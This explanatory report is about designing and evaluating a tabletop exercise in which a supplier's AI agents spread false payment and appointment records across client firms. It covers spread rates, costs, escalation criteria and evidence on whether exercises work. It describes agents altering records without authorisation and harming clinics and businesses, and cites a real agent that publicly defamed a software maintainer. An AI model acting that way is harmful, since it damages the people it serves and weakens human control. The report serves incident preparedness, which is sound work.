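| 6 hours | 2 | 20 | Hour 38, Thursday noon |
| 3 hours | 4 | 80 | Hour 19, Wednesday 5 p.m. |
| 1.5 hours | 8 | 400 | Hour 9.5, Wednesday 7.30 a.m. |

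The exercise uses the middle case because responders can still change the outcome. In the fast case, every client has wrong records by the time the supplier notices at 10 a.m., so a suspension comes too late to spare any. In the slow case, the supplier has more than a day before the agents reach everyone and could reasonably let its engineers investigate first. In the middle case, it has seven hours, and the number of affected clients doubles every three hours. That timing suits a drill, but it isn't evidence that real agents would spread at that speed.

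Although the formula is as short as ShakeOut's formula for slip, nobody has measured *d* the way geologists had measured the slip rate. Gomez and colleagues list doubling time among the measures that other fields use, but say there is no established method for measuring how an AI incident spreads. They cite research in which harmful content spread through a network of AI agents in logarithmic time, the pattern that repeated doubling produces. That research lends some support to the shape of the curve, but does not show how fast an incident would spread in a record-keeping service.

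Even the assumption that the number of affected clients doubles could be wrong, because all 400 depend on one supplier and a fault could reach them all at once. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Gomez and colleagues distinguish such common-cause failures from contagion, in which one failure sets off the next. Doubling makes sense only for contagion, so the clients in this scenario have to exchange records. When an agent alters a firm's bank details, the false details go to the firm's customers, and their agents start making changes too. A team that would rather rehearse a faulty update should drop the doubling formula and begin with all 400 clients affected.

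Twelve hours is also short compared with the eight days that passed before OpenAI's alert in July 2026. Gomez and colleagues give more extreme cases from conventional cybersecurity. The SolarWinds attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone discovered them, and their compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. NotPetya struck so many systems almost simultaneously that defenders had no time to detect it.

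The count at detection depends only on the number of doublings so far. Four doublings turn 5 clients into 80, whether each takes three hours or two days. A team that finds a 12-hour detection delay too optimistic can therefore use an eight-day delay and a two-day doubling time and still start with 80 clients. But participants would then have two days before the next doubling, which would remove most of the time pressure.

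### What the incident costs

In the middle case, the loss is a simple product:

80 clients × 3 days × $50,000 a day = $12 million

This figure assumes that the supplier suspends the service the moment it detects the problem. A later suspension costs more, by an amount that depends on the speed:

| Doubling time | Suspension at hour 12 | At hour 15 | At hour 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 clients, $3 million | 28 clients, $4.2 million | 40 clients, $6 million |
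| 3 hours | 80 clients, $12 million | 160 clients, $24 million | 320 clients, $48 million |
| 1.5 hours | 400 clients, $60 million | 400 clients, $60 million | 400 clients, $60 million |

In the calculation, all clients are alike and recover fully after three days. But missed appointments at a clinic may do more harm than a late invoice payment at a shop, and some records may never be recovered. The facilitator needs the dollar figures mainly to compare decisions.

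### Does the unknown speed matter?

Since nobody knows the doubling time, the designers should check whether it affects the right decision by working out the best choice for each possible value. If the best choice is always the same, they can pick any doubling time and run the exercise. If it changes, they write a branch for each case.

Suppose the supplier can suspend the service at hour 12 or wait until hour 18, when its engineers will know whether the agents are responsible. The reports might have another cause, such as a fault in the clients' own software. A suspension lasts three days whatever the cause, because the supplier must check every installation before restarting it.

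If the agents are responsible, an early suspension saves $120,000 for each client it spares, which is the $150,000 that the client would have lost minus the $30,000 that the suspension costs it. If they are not, the suspension costs 400 clients $30,000 each, or $12 million, for nothing. The supplier should therefore suspend at once if its confidence that the agents are responsible is greater than:

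$12 million ÷ ($12 million + saving from suspending early)

| Doubling time | Clients spared by suspending at hour 12 | Saving if the agents are responsible | Confidence needed to suspend at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 | $2.4 million | 83% |
| 3 hours | 240 | $28.8 million | 29% |
| 1.5 hours | 0 | None | An early suspension never pays |

If the supplier is certain that the agents are responsible, suspending them at hour 12 is at least as good as waiting, whatever the speed, so the doubling time makes no difference to the drill. If the supplier is only 50 per cent sure, it should suspend at once in the middle case but wait in the slow one, so the designers need separate branches for different speeds. Whether speed matters therefore depends partly on how ambiguous the designers make the first reports.

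In the fast case, once the agents have reached all 400 clients, suspending the service sooner saves nothing under these assumptions, because the loss per client is fixed. In reality, the agents might keep damaging records that are still correct, and suspending sooner would then prevent further losses. If a panel thought so, the designers would have to make the loss grow with each hour the service runs.

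Participants could also try to measure the speed by counting affected clients twice, three hours apart. In the middle case, the agents would reach another 80 clients during those three hours, at a cost of $12 million.

### Applying the published criteria

In Gomez and colleagues' framework, an assessor follows a flowchart to one of three results. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means offering them information or asking for support, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response. The assessor first asks whether an AI system helped to cause the incident. If this is uncertain, the assessor provisionally keeps the case while investigators gather evidence. The supplier can therefore continue through the flowchart at 10 a.m. without knowing whether its agents are responsible.

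The group will probably argue most about a later question, whether the developer "lacks confirmed ability" to intervene, correct or shut down the system. If so, the incident goes straight to escalation. In the scenario the supplier is also the developer, and it has an off switch that it has never used on all 400 clients at once. On a strict reading, an ability that hasn't been tested at that scale isn't confirmed, so the supplier should escalate immediately. Gomez and colleagues seem to read the words more loosely. When they tried the framework on a real agent that had publicly defamed a software maintainer, they judged that the developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the underlying model. The facilitator should let the group settle on a reading and record it.

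If the group decides that the supplier has control, the assessor looks for a pattern. Incidents with the same technical cause within about 30 days count as one, so the assessor treats the 80 clients' losses as a single incident. The assessor then grades the harm on a five-level scale and escalates at Level 4, which covers serious and potentially lasting harm. Three days of wrong payment details look more like Level 3, unless some records turn out to be unrecoverable.

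While harm is confirmed only in the home country, the result is likely to be an alert, because the supplier can suspend every agent from its own offices and the damage seems reversible. Confirmed harm in a second country leads to escalation. A single message from abroad can therefore change the correct answer, so the designers should choose its timing carefully.

The designers can also run the sensitivity check on thresholds. The table applies two thresholds from other laws to the situation at hour 12. The 10 per cent test comes from EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, so its use here is only an analogy. The $1 billion test comes from California's law on advanced AI.

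| Threshold | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of clients affected | No (5%) | Yes (20%) | Yes (100%) |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | No | No | No |
| Confirmed harm in two countries | Yes, once confirmed | Yes, once confirmed | Yes, once confirmed |

Only the result of the 10 per cent threshold depends on speed. A group that relied on it would have to count clients before it knew whom to call, and in the slow case the count wouldn't reach 40 until 4 p.m. The two-country rule is easier to apply because one of the first five clients is abroad. The designers chose that detail, though, and if all five were in the home country, the result of this rule would depend on speed too.

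### The injects

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that criteria work only if it is clear what data each party has at each point in an incident. Injects need the same clarity. In this scenario, the supplier sees its own monitoring but not the harm, the clients see wrong records but not their cause, and the authorities know only what people tell them.

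| Wednesday | Who receives it | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 a.m. | Supplier | Five clients have complained in an hour that payment details or appointments changed overnight. One blames a new employee. |
| 10.20 a.m. | Supplier | The monitoring screen shows unusual changes at 20 clients. An engineer warns that it doesn't cover everyone. |
| 10.45 a.m. | Cybersecurity agency | A town council in the neighbouring country reports an attack by foreign criminals. It uses the same agent. |
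| 11.15 a.m. | Supplier and agency | A trade association says 150 members have reported wrong records. It hasn't checked the reports. |
| 11.30 a.m. | Health regulator | A clinic asks the supplier to keep the service running, because it has no other copy of today's appointments. |
| Noon | Supplier | One client switched its agent off and the changes stopped. Another did the same and they continued. |
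| 1.00 p.m. | Everyone | The supplier has a reliable count of affected clients, and confirms that its agents are responsible and that clients in both countries have wrong records. |

The early reports conflict on points that affect the decision. Twenty affected clients would fit the slow case and 150 would suggest something faster, but 20 may be too low and 150 too high. Both noon reports are true. The second client is still receiving altered records from a trading partner whose agent is running. The facilitator knows this but tells participants only if they ask.

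The council's message also tests the participants' restraint. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that if a foreign connection seems plausible, governments use a pre-agreed technical channel before publicly blaming anyone. The facilitator can ask who would place that call and whether they have the number.

### A branch for each speed

All three branches share the morning's injects and separate at 1 p.m., when the reliable count arrives.

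| Branch | Count if the group suspended at 10 a.m. | Count if the service is still running | What the group decides next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 28 | Whether most clients can keep or regain the service |
| Middle | 80 | 160 | If the service is running, whether to suspend it before the agents reach the other 240; if not, when to restart |
| Fast | 400 | 400 | Which clients get help first |

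If the group suspends at another time, the facilitator can calculate the count from the formula. A group with only two hours should play the middle branch. At the end, the facilitator can read out the counts for the other two branches and ask whether anyone would have acted differently. People who suspended at 10 a.m. might defend that choice in the middle case but regret it in the slow one.

### The card for participants

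Participants need to know which facts the organisers made up, but if they knew the doubling time at the start, they could work out the answer. The card therefore says that the speed is assumed and leaves the value for the debrief:

- The supplier, its clients and the incident are invented.
- We chose the speed of spread, the time of discovery and the number of clients to give you a decision to make. They do not come from data, and we will tell you the speed afterwards.
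- We have guessed the costs. Nobody has yet asked real clients.
- The criteria for involving other countries come from a published proposal. They are not law.
- We have not established whether the agency could order a suspension. Please say what you would do in either case.
- Some of the messages you receive will be incomplete or wrong.
- Please do not quote today's numbers as estimates of what AI agents would do.

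The organisers should attach the full table of parameters to the after-action report. Otherwise someone who missed the exercise may see the $12 million in the report and mistake it for a result.

### A published case for comparison

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should have to report certain incidents to a government agency. He illustrates the proposal with an invented case. An AI company discovers that someone has used its system to prepare deceptive e-mails to employees of an electricity grid, presumably to bring the grid down. Six hours later, the company phones the agency, describes the attack and passes on what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack hasn't yet happened and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty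 days after the report, the agency begins to investigate the cause.

The case needs no rate of spread or estimate of loss, because the agency steps in before any damage occurs. It shows clearly who tells whom and when. As an exercise, though, it would give participants little to decide. Only one agency is involved, so nobody disputes who leads. The reports don't conflict, and every step works. Ortega wrote the case to explain how the proposed rules would operate, and that explanation is easier to follow when nothing goes wrong.

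Ortega would require companies to report incidents immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery. In the middle case of the records scenario, a supplier that took six hours, as the company he describes did, would phone the agency at 4 p.m., when the agents had reached 320 clients. One that used the full 24 hours would call at 10 a.m. on Thursday, 17 hours after the agents had reached all 400. The 24-hour limit would help only if the incident spread slowly or had not yet begun to cause harm.

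Ortega also reports how quickly authorities acted in past emergencies, which designers can use to estimate how long an official decision takes. On 11 September 2001, the US aviation authority closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident began, and the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island meltdown. Evacuating a town is much harder than switching off software, so an authority should be able to act faster in this scenario. But if it took 36 hours from the start of the incident, the agents would have reached 320 clients even in the slow case.

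It is also unclear whether the supplier would have to report. Ortega limits the rules to the most advanced systems and the gravest threats to national security, and a $12 million loss at councils and small firms seems too minor. However, he counts early warnings as incidents if they weaken a claim the company made about the system's safety. A supplier that had claimed its agents could not act outside human direction would probably have to report. Participants could usefully debate this before they reach the suspension.

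### What each approach would change

Designers who followed ShakeOut would keep the middle case and put most of their effort into its consequences. They would decide which 80 clients have wrong records and hold short panels with payroll staff, clinic managers and banks. The banks might point out that Friday's wages will go to the wrong accounts unless someone corrects the details by Thursday afternoon, which would give participants a real deadline. The designers would also publish their reasons for choosing a three-hour doubling time, although making a good exercise is a much weaker reason than the ShakeOut team had for choosing its fault.

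A team that preferred many scenarios would refuse to rely on one speed. It might declare two dimensions, a doubling time of three hours or two days and a detection delay of 12 hours or eight days:

| | Detection after 12 hours | Detection after 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 hours | 80 clients | 400 clients |
| Doubling every 2 days | 6 clients | 80 clients |

The team would then look for preparations that help in most of the cells. A rehearsed suspension would protect clients in three of the four. Keeping copies of important records where the agent can't alter them would help in all four, so a client could reasonably do this before anyone has established how fast such incidents spread.

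Hazard analysts drawing the control diagram would probably find the problem in the noon inject early, since a client can switch off its own agent but not its trading partner's. Loss specialists would then replace the $50,000 with a range. If that range were $10,000 to $200,000 a day, the middle case would cost between $2.4 million and $48 million. Across all three speeds, with suspension at hour 12, the loss would run from $600,000 to $240 million, a factor of 400. The team would then have to repeat the sensitivity check, because a higher loss per client makes early suspension worthwhile at lower confidence.

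If the designers left the consequences open, they would keep the 10 a.m. complaints and the two decisions and remove most of the rest. A group might then ask all 400 clients to disconnect their own agents, which the formula does not cover. An IT manager from a real client could estimate how many clients would read the message within an hour and know what to do. The facilitator would rule on the result and write down the reasons. The next group's designers could then use the manager's estimate as a parameter marked "Experts".

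## Whether such exercises improve preparedness

Suppose the supplier's staff play the records scenario for two hours and leave saying it was useful. The company may be no better prepared than it was that morning. When organisers say an exercise worked, they can mean any of four things:

| Outcome | What it would look like for the supplier |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate the exercise as realistic and useful |
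| Gaps found | They discover that nobody knows who can suspend the service |
| Plans changed | The company names that person and tests the off switch |
| Performance | In a real incident, the company suspends the service sooner than it otherwise would have |

Organisations hold exercises to perform better in real emergencies, but performance is the hardest outcome to observe. Serious emergencies are rare, and nobody can rerun one to see how the organisation would have performed without the exercise.

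### ShakeOut's record since 2008

USGS's *ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario Completed* reports that the drill based on ShakeOut involved more than 5,000 emergency responders and 5.5 million members of the public. Those figures measure how many people the drill reached, but what southern Californians built or repaired afterwards is better evidence of its effect.

In a talk in June 2026, Jones listed the changes she counts as outcomes of the scenario. Owners have retrofitted more than 15,000 dangerous buildings. Los Angeles now requires owners to strengthen certain concrete buildings and buildings with a weak ground floor, and six nearby cities adopted rules on weak ground floors between 2017 and 2024. The Los Angeles water department has committed to an earthquake-resistant network. Southern California Edison has a programme to strengthen the backbone of its power grid, and the region's gas company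 has one for shutoff valves on each side of the San Andreas Fault.

Other warnings went unheeded. All of the region's imported water still crosses the fault without safeguards, although lack of water was the largest cause of lost business in the 2008 estimates. Petroleum pipelines cross it without shutoff valves. Jones expects the ShakeOut earthquake to leave only 49 per cent of buildings in downtown Los Angeles fully usable.

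This is a lead designer's account of her own project, and nobody knows how many of the changes would have happened anyway. Many of the retrofits were done because city law required them. If Los Angeles passed that law because of ShakeOut, the retrofits are part of the scenario's effect. But later earthquakes, such as Japan's in 2011, may have been reason enough to pass it. Jones also argued for the law herself, so her personal influence is hard to separate from the scenario's.

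The gas valves are stronger evidence than the number of buildings. In the scenario, gas pipelines break and explode at Cajon Pass, and by 2009 a working group was dealing with the pass. The scenario explains such a specific repair more convincingly than general worry about earthquakes does. In the same scenario, petrol from another pipeline feeds the fire, yet the petroleum pipelines still have no valves. The scenario included both problems, but it could not force the pipelines' owners to pay for repairs.

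Southern California has not had an earthquake of ShakeOut's size since 2008, so the region's performance in one remains untested.

### Why ShakeOut needs a second version

The US Geological Survey, Jones's centre and the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC) are leading a revised scenario, ShakeOut 2.0, due in early 2028. According to a 2026 SCEC talk, the main earthquake will resemble the original one and be followed by a large aftershock in the Los Angeles area. The 2008 team chose aftershocks for the exercise but left their damage out of the published totals.

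The early simulations predicted strong, slow shaking in greater Los Angeles because connected sediment basins would channel the waves towards it. Yeh and Olsen (2024) have since pointed out, in *Waveguide or Not?*, that those simulations omitted important features of the model. Several teams had agreed in 2008, but their agreement did not expose the omission because they all shared it.

The region has also changed since the original scenario, which put about 1,000 people in a typical high-rise at 10 a.m. Remote work has probably reduced that number. Builders have developed land near the fault, and owners have strengthened some of the weakest buildings. SCEC's October 2026 workshop also covered hazards an earthquake can trigger, including chemical spills, air contamination and dam failures.

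*ShakeOut Scenario 2.0* (SCEC, 2026) describes plans to estimate the losses that retrofits will prevent and the losses to expect because some of the first scenario's recommendations were not enacted. These estimates could show what the retrofits are worth, but they won't establish that the first scenario caused the retrofits. Jones and Keith Porter worked on the original and are among the workshop's organisers, so outside reviewers should check the estimates.

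### What studies of exercises measure

Most research on exercises does not examine what happens in a real emergency. Vykopal and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for work on tabletop exercises in computing and engineering. Two of them independently screened 140 papers, and the team kept 14 on IT or industrial control systems.

Only three of the 14 papers in the review addressed how to assess participants. One proposed having observers score timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through participants' reflections, group discussions or surveys, and none of the six reported using a specific research method. The review is therefore a poor basis for claiming that exercises improve performance or that they don't.

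Researchers in health care have published more, but often with similar measures. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises*. They call exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but say exercise programmes need more rigorous evaluation. In another review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, 10 of the 15 articles each describe a single exercise. One of the more careful studies, by So in 2019, examined a virtual tabletop exercise about emergencies involving children. It used independent evaluators and surveyed participants again after one month and six months.

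*Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* has a more typical design. Researchers gave 78 health professionals, administrators and community workers a questionnaire before and after training, and scores rose substantially in all three groups. But the training also included lectures, and there was no untrained comparison group, so the scores might have risen as much without the tabletop exercise. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a four-and-a-half-hour programme for 90 nurses from 30 institutions and does not mention an untrained group.

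Some researchers have made controlled comparisons. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a rapid review, cites work by Mirzaei and colleagues in which lectures improved preparedness and lectures combined with tabletop exercises improved it more. If both groups had the same hours of training, this is better evidence that the exercise adds something. The review also cites a structured programme for hospital nurses, by Lin and colleagues, that improved several measures of readiness compared with a control group. The studies in this review mainly concern knowledge, skills and people's confidence in their abilities, so they still don't show how people would perform in an emergency.

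### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Local health services had held two relevant exercises two months earlier. In Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise, 108 people, mainly commanders, used a new plan for distributing about 400 casualties among hospitals. A week later, Exercise Socrates rehearsed a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 simulated casualties.

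Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ:

| What respondents rated | Exercised | Not exercised | Probability |
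|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.49 |

People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but they didn't rate their own response much higher. The rating of personal training was the only one of 18 such measures that clearly differed.

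The exercises may still have worked. With so few respondents, the true difference in self-rated response could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.5. Staff who had taken part also helped colleagues who hadn't, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The interviews contain more specific evidence. One participant said that having learned to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries changed decisions on the night. Another said that managers would not have followed the new casualty plan without the confidence Socrates gave them in it. Investigators could check both claims against hospital records. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence strong and objective, but that overstates what responders' own accounts can show. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which one interviewee said had helped to test the plan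 in the exercises.

Two of the five respondents who attended only Elsa, the tabletop exercise, said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 19 of the 20 who attended only Socrates, the real-time exercise. Five people are too few to judge tabletop exercises by, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose work on the night was different. But *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* also reports that a hospital exercise with 103 people made up to look injured revealed several problems that earlier tabletop exercises had missed.

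The police had also taken part in an exercise, with much worse results. Winchester Accord, in May 2016, was a mock terrorist attack in which firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that two fire officers contacted the police about the breakdown in communication. A year later, 26 minutes after the real explosion, the police duty officer was struggling to manage his roles and was hard to reach by phone, according to the same article. The officer denied that he had been overwhelmed, but the inquiry's chair ruled that he had too much to do.

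In 2022, Greater Manchester Police accepted the inquiry's findings, and its chief constable admitted that the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the inquiry also found that some agencies had no system for making sure their staff learned from exercises. Detecting the force's failure to act required checking, months after Winchester Accord, whether it had fixed the gaps the exercise exposed. A satisfaction survey or a count of those gaps would have missed it.

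### Whether rehearsal can leave people worse prepared

An exercise can create false confidence in two ways. Participants may believe they can handle the rehearsed incident when they can't, or they may become good at handling that incident but worse at handling a different one.

The hospital study is evidence of the first danger, because staff could have left the earlier tabletop exercises believing their plan was sound. The Manchester survey is weaker evidence. Its respondents thought more highly of their training but did not clearly respond better, which could mean that their confidence was misplaced or that the survey was too small to detect a real improvement.

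Evidence for the second danger is weaker still. The usual example is Britain's preparation for influenza before Covid, in which planners made the mistake of leaving other pandemics out of their assessments. That doesn't show that rehearsing for influenza made anyone worse at handling a coronavirus. To show that, researchers would have to compare how people who had rehearsed and people who hadn't handled the same unfamiliar emergency.

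The Manchester exercises closely resembled the bombing that followed. Participants mentioned that the numbers of casualties were similar and that everything was fresh in their minds, and one doubted whether the practice would have helped as much after six months. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how they would have handled a chemical leak, or a bombing two years later. But staff did improvise on the night, for example by keeping injured children and parents together, which is slight evidence against the idea that rehearsal makes people rigid.

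Even if rehearsal does some harm, it can still be worthwhile. It improves performance on average when:

chance of the rehearsed kind of incident × gain > chance of another kind × loss

If practice raises a team's score by 20 points on the rehearsed kind of incident and lowers it by 10 on any other, the exercise helps on average when the chance that the next incident is the rehearsed kind is more than one in three. Earthquake planners can be fairly confident that the next disaster will involve broken pipes and blocked roads. A company that rehearses a slow spread of false records cannot be as confident about its next AI incident, so the size of the loss on other kinds of incident matters more.

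### What followed the AI exercises

The clearest change to a plan after an AI exercise is a playbook from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA said it would use lessons from its two exercises in a guide to cooperation on AI security incidents, and it published the finished guide in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. (JCDC is the agency's partnership with industry.)

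CISA's playbook is a more substantial result than participant satisfaction or a list of gaps, but CISA does not appear to have published a follow-up on whether companies have adopted it, or whether companies that use it share information faster during an incident. The organisers of the other AI exercises, including RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology, don't appear to have published a follow-up on their recommendations either.

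A basic follow-up would take little effort. RAND recommended clarifying who has authority over foreign influence campaigns, so someone could ask the relevant agencies a year later whether they had done it. The after-action report could make this easier by giving each recommendation an owner, a deadline and a way to check whether it was carried out. For the records scenario, the check might be an unannounced phone call at 3 a.m. to see how long it takes to reach the person who can suspend the service.

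The US standards institute NIST plans to set up a community of organisations concerned with AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that tabletop exercises could help it identify priority gaps. If members also recorded which gaps they had closed, they would soon know more about the value of AI exercises than anyone does now.

### A test that organisers could run

Organisers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether exercises work, but they could run a randomised trial with small groups and short scenarios. They would randomly assign groups of four people to one of three sessions of equal length:

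- One detailed scenario, the spread of false records.
- Three short scenarios, only one of which involves false records.
- A discussion of the company's response plan, with no scenario.

The last session is the control, needed to tell whether any improvement comes simply from spending two hours thinking about emergencies. Designers disagree about whether to use one detailed scenario or many, and comparing the other two sessions would test this.

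Two months later, every group would face two new incidents in random order. One would be a variant of the false-records incident. In the other, criminals with stolen passwords would be changing the records, and clients would need their AI agents to restore the correct ones. Suspending the agents would be right in the first incident but a mistake in the second. If it were right in both, a group that had learned only to suspend agents would look well prepared.

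Facilitators should follow a fixed script, so that a generous ruling doesn't help one group more than another. Each group would write down its decisions, the reasons for them and the time. Two scorers who don't know which session the group attended would mark the answers, using criteria the organisers published before play. They could award points for naming who has authority, asking for the right evidence, acting before the deadline and limiting harm to clients. Participants would also rate their confidence before seeing their scores.

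The main patterns would be fairly easy to interpret:

| Exercised groups compared with the discussion groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Better on both incidents | The exercise taught something general |
| Better on false records, the same on stolen passwords | People learned to handle one kind of incident |
| Better on false records, worse on stolen passwords | Rehearsal harmed their response to a different incident |
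| More confident, but no better on either | The exercise created false confidence |

The trial would need about 25 groups for each kind of session, or 300 people in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference between any two kinds, meaning 0.8 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary between groups.) Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 groups for each kind, or 756 people. RAND has already run hundreds of games, usually with more than four people in each, so a few organisations working together could run even the larger trial.

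Written decisions are still only a substitute for performance. A large AI company could measure performance more directly by randomly choosing which of its response teams exercise this quarter and which wait until the next, then comparing how the teams handle real alerts in the meantime. OpenAI, for instance, could measure how often each team meets its 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts.

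Serious incidents would be too rare for this comparison, but near-misses might be common enough. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies that record near-misses consistently could compare teams within months. They should count delays and wrong decisions rather than near-misses, since a team that has just done an exercise may notice more near-misses.
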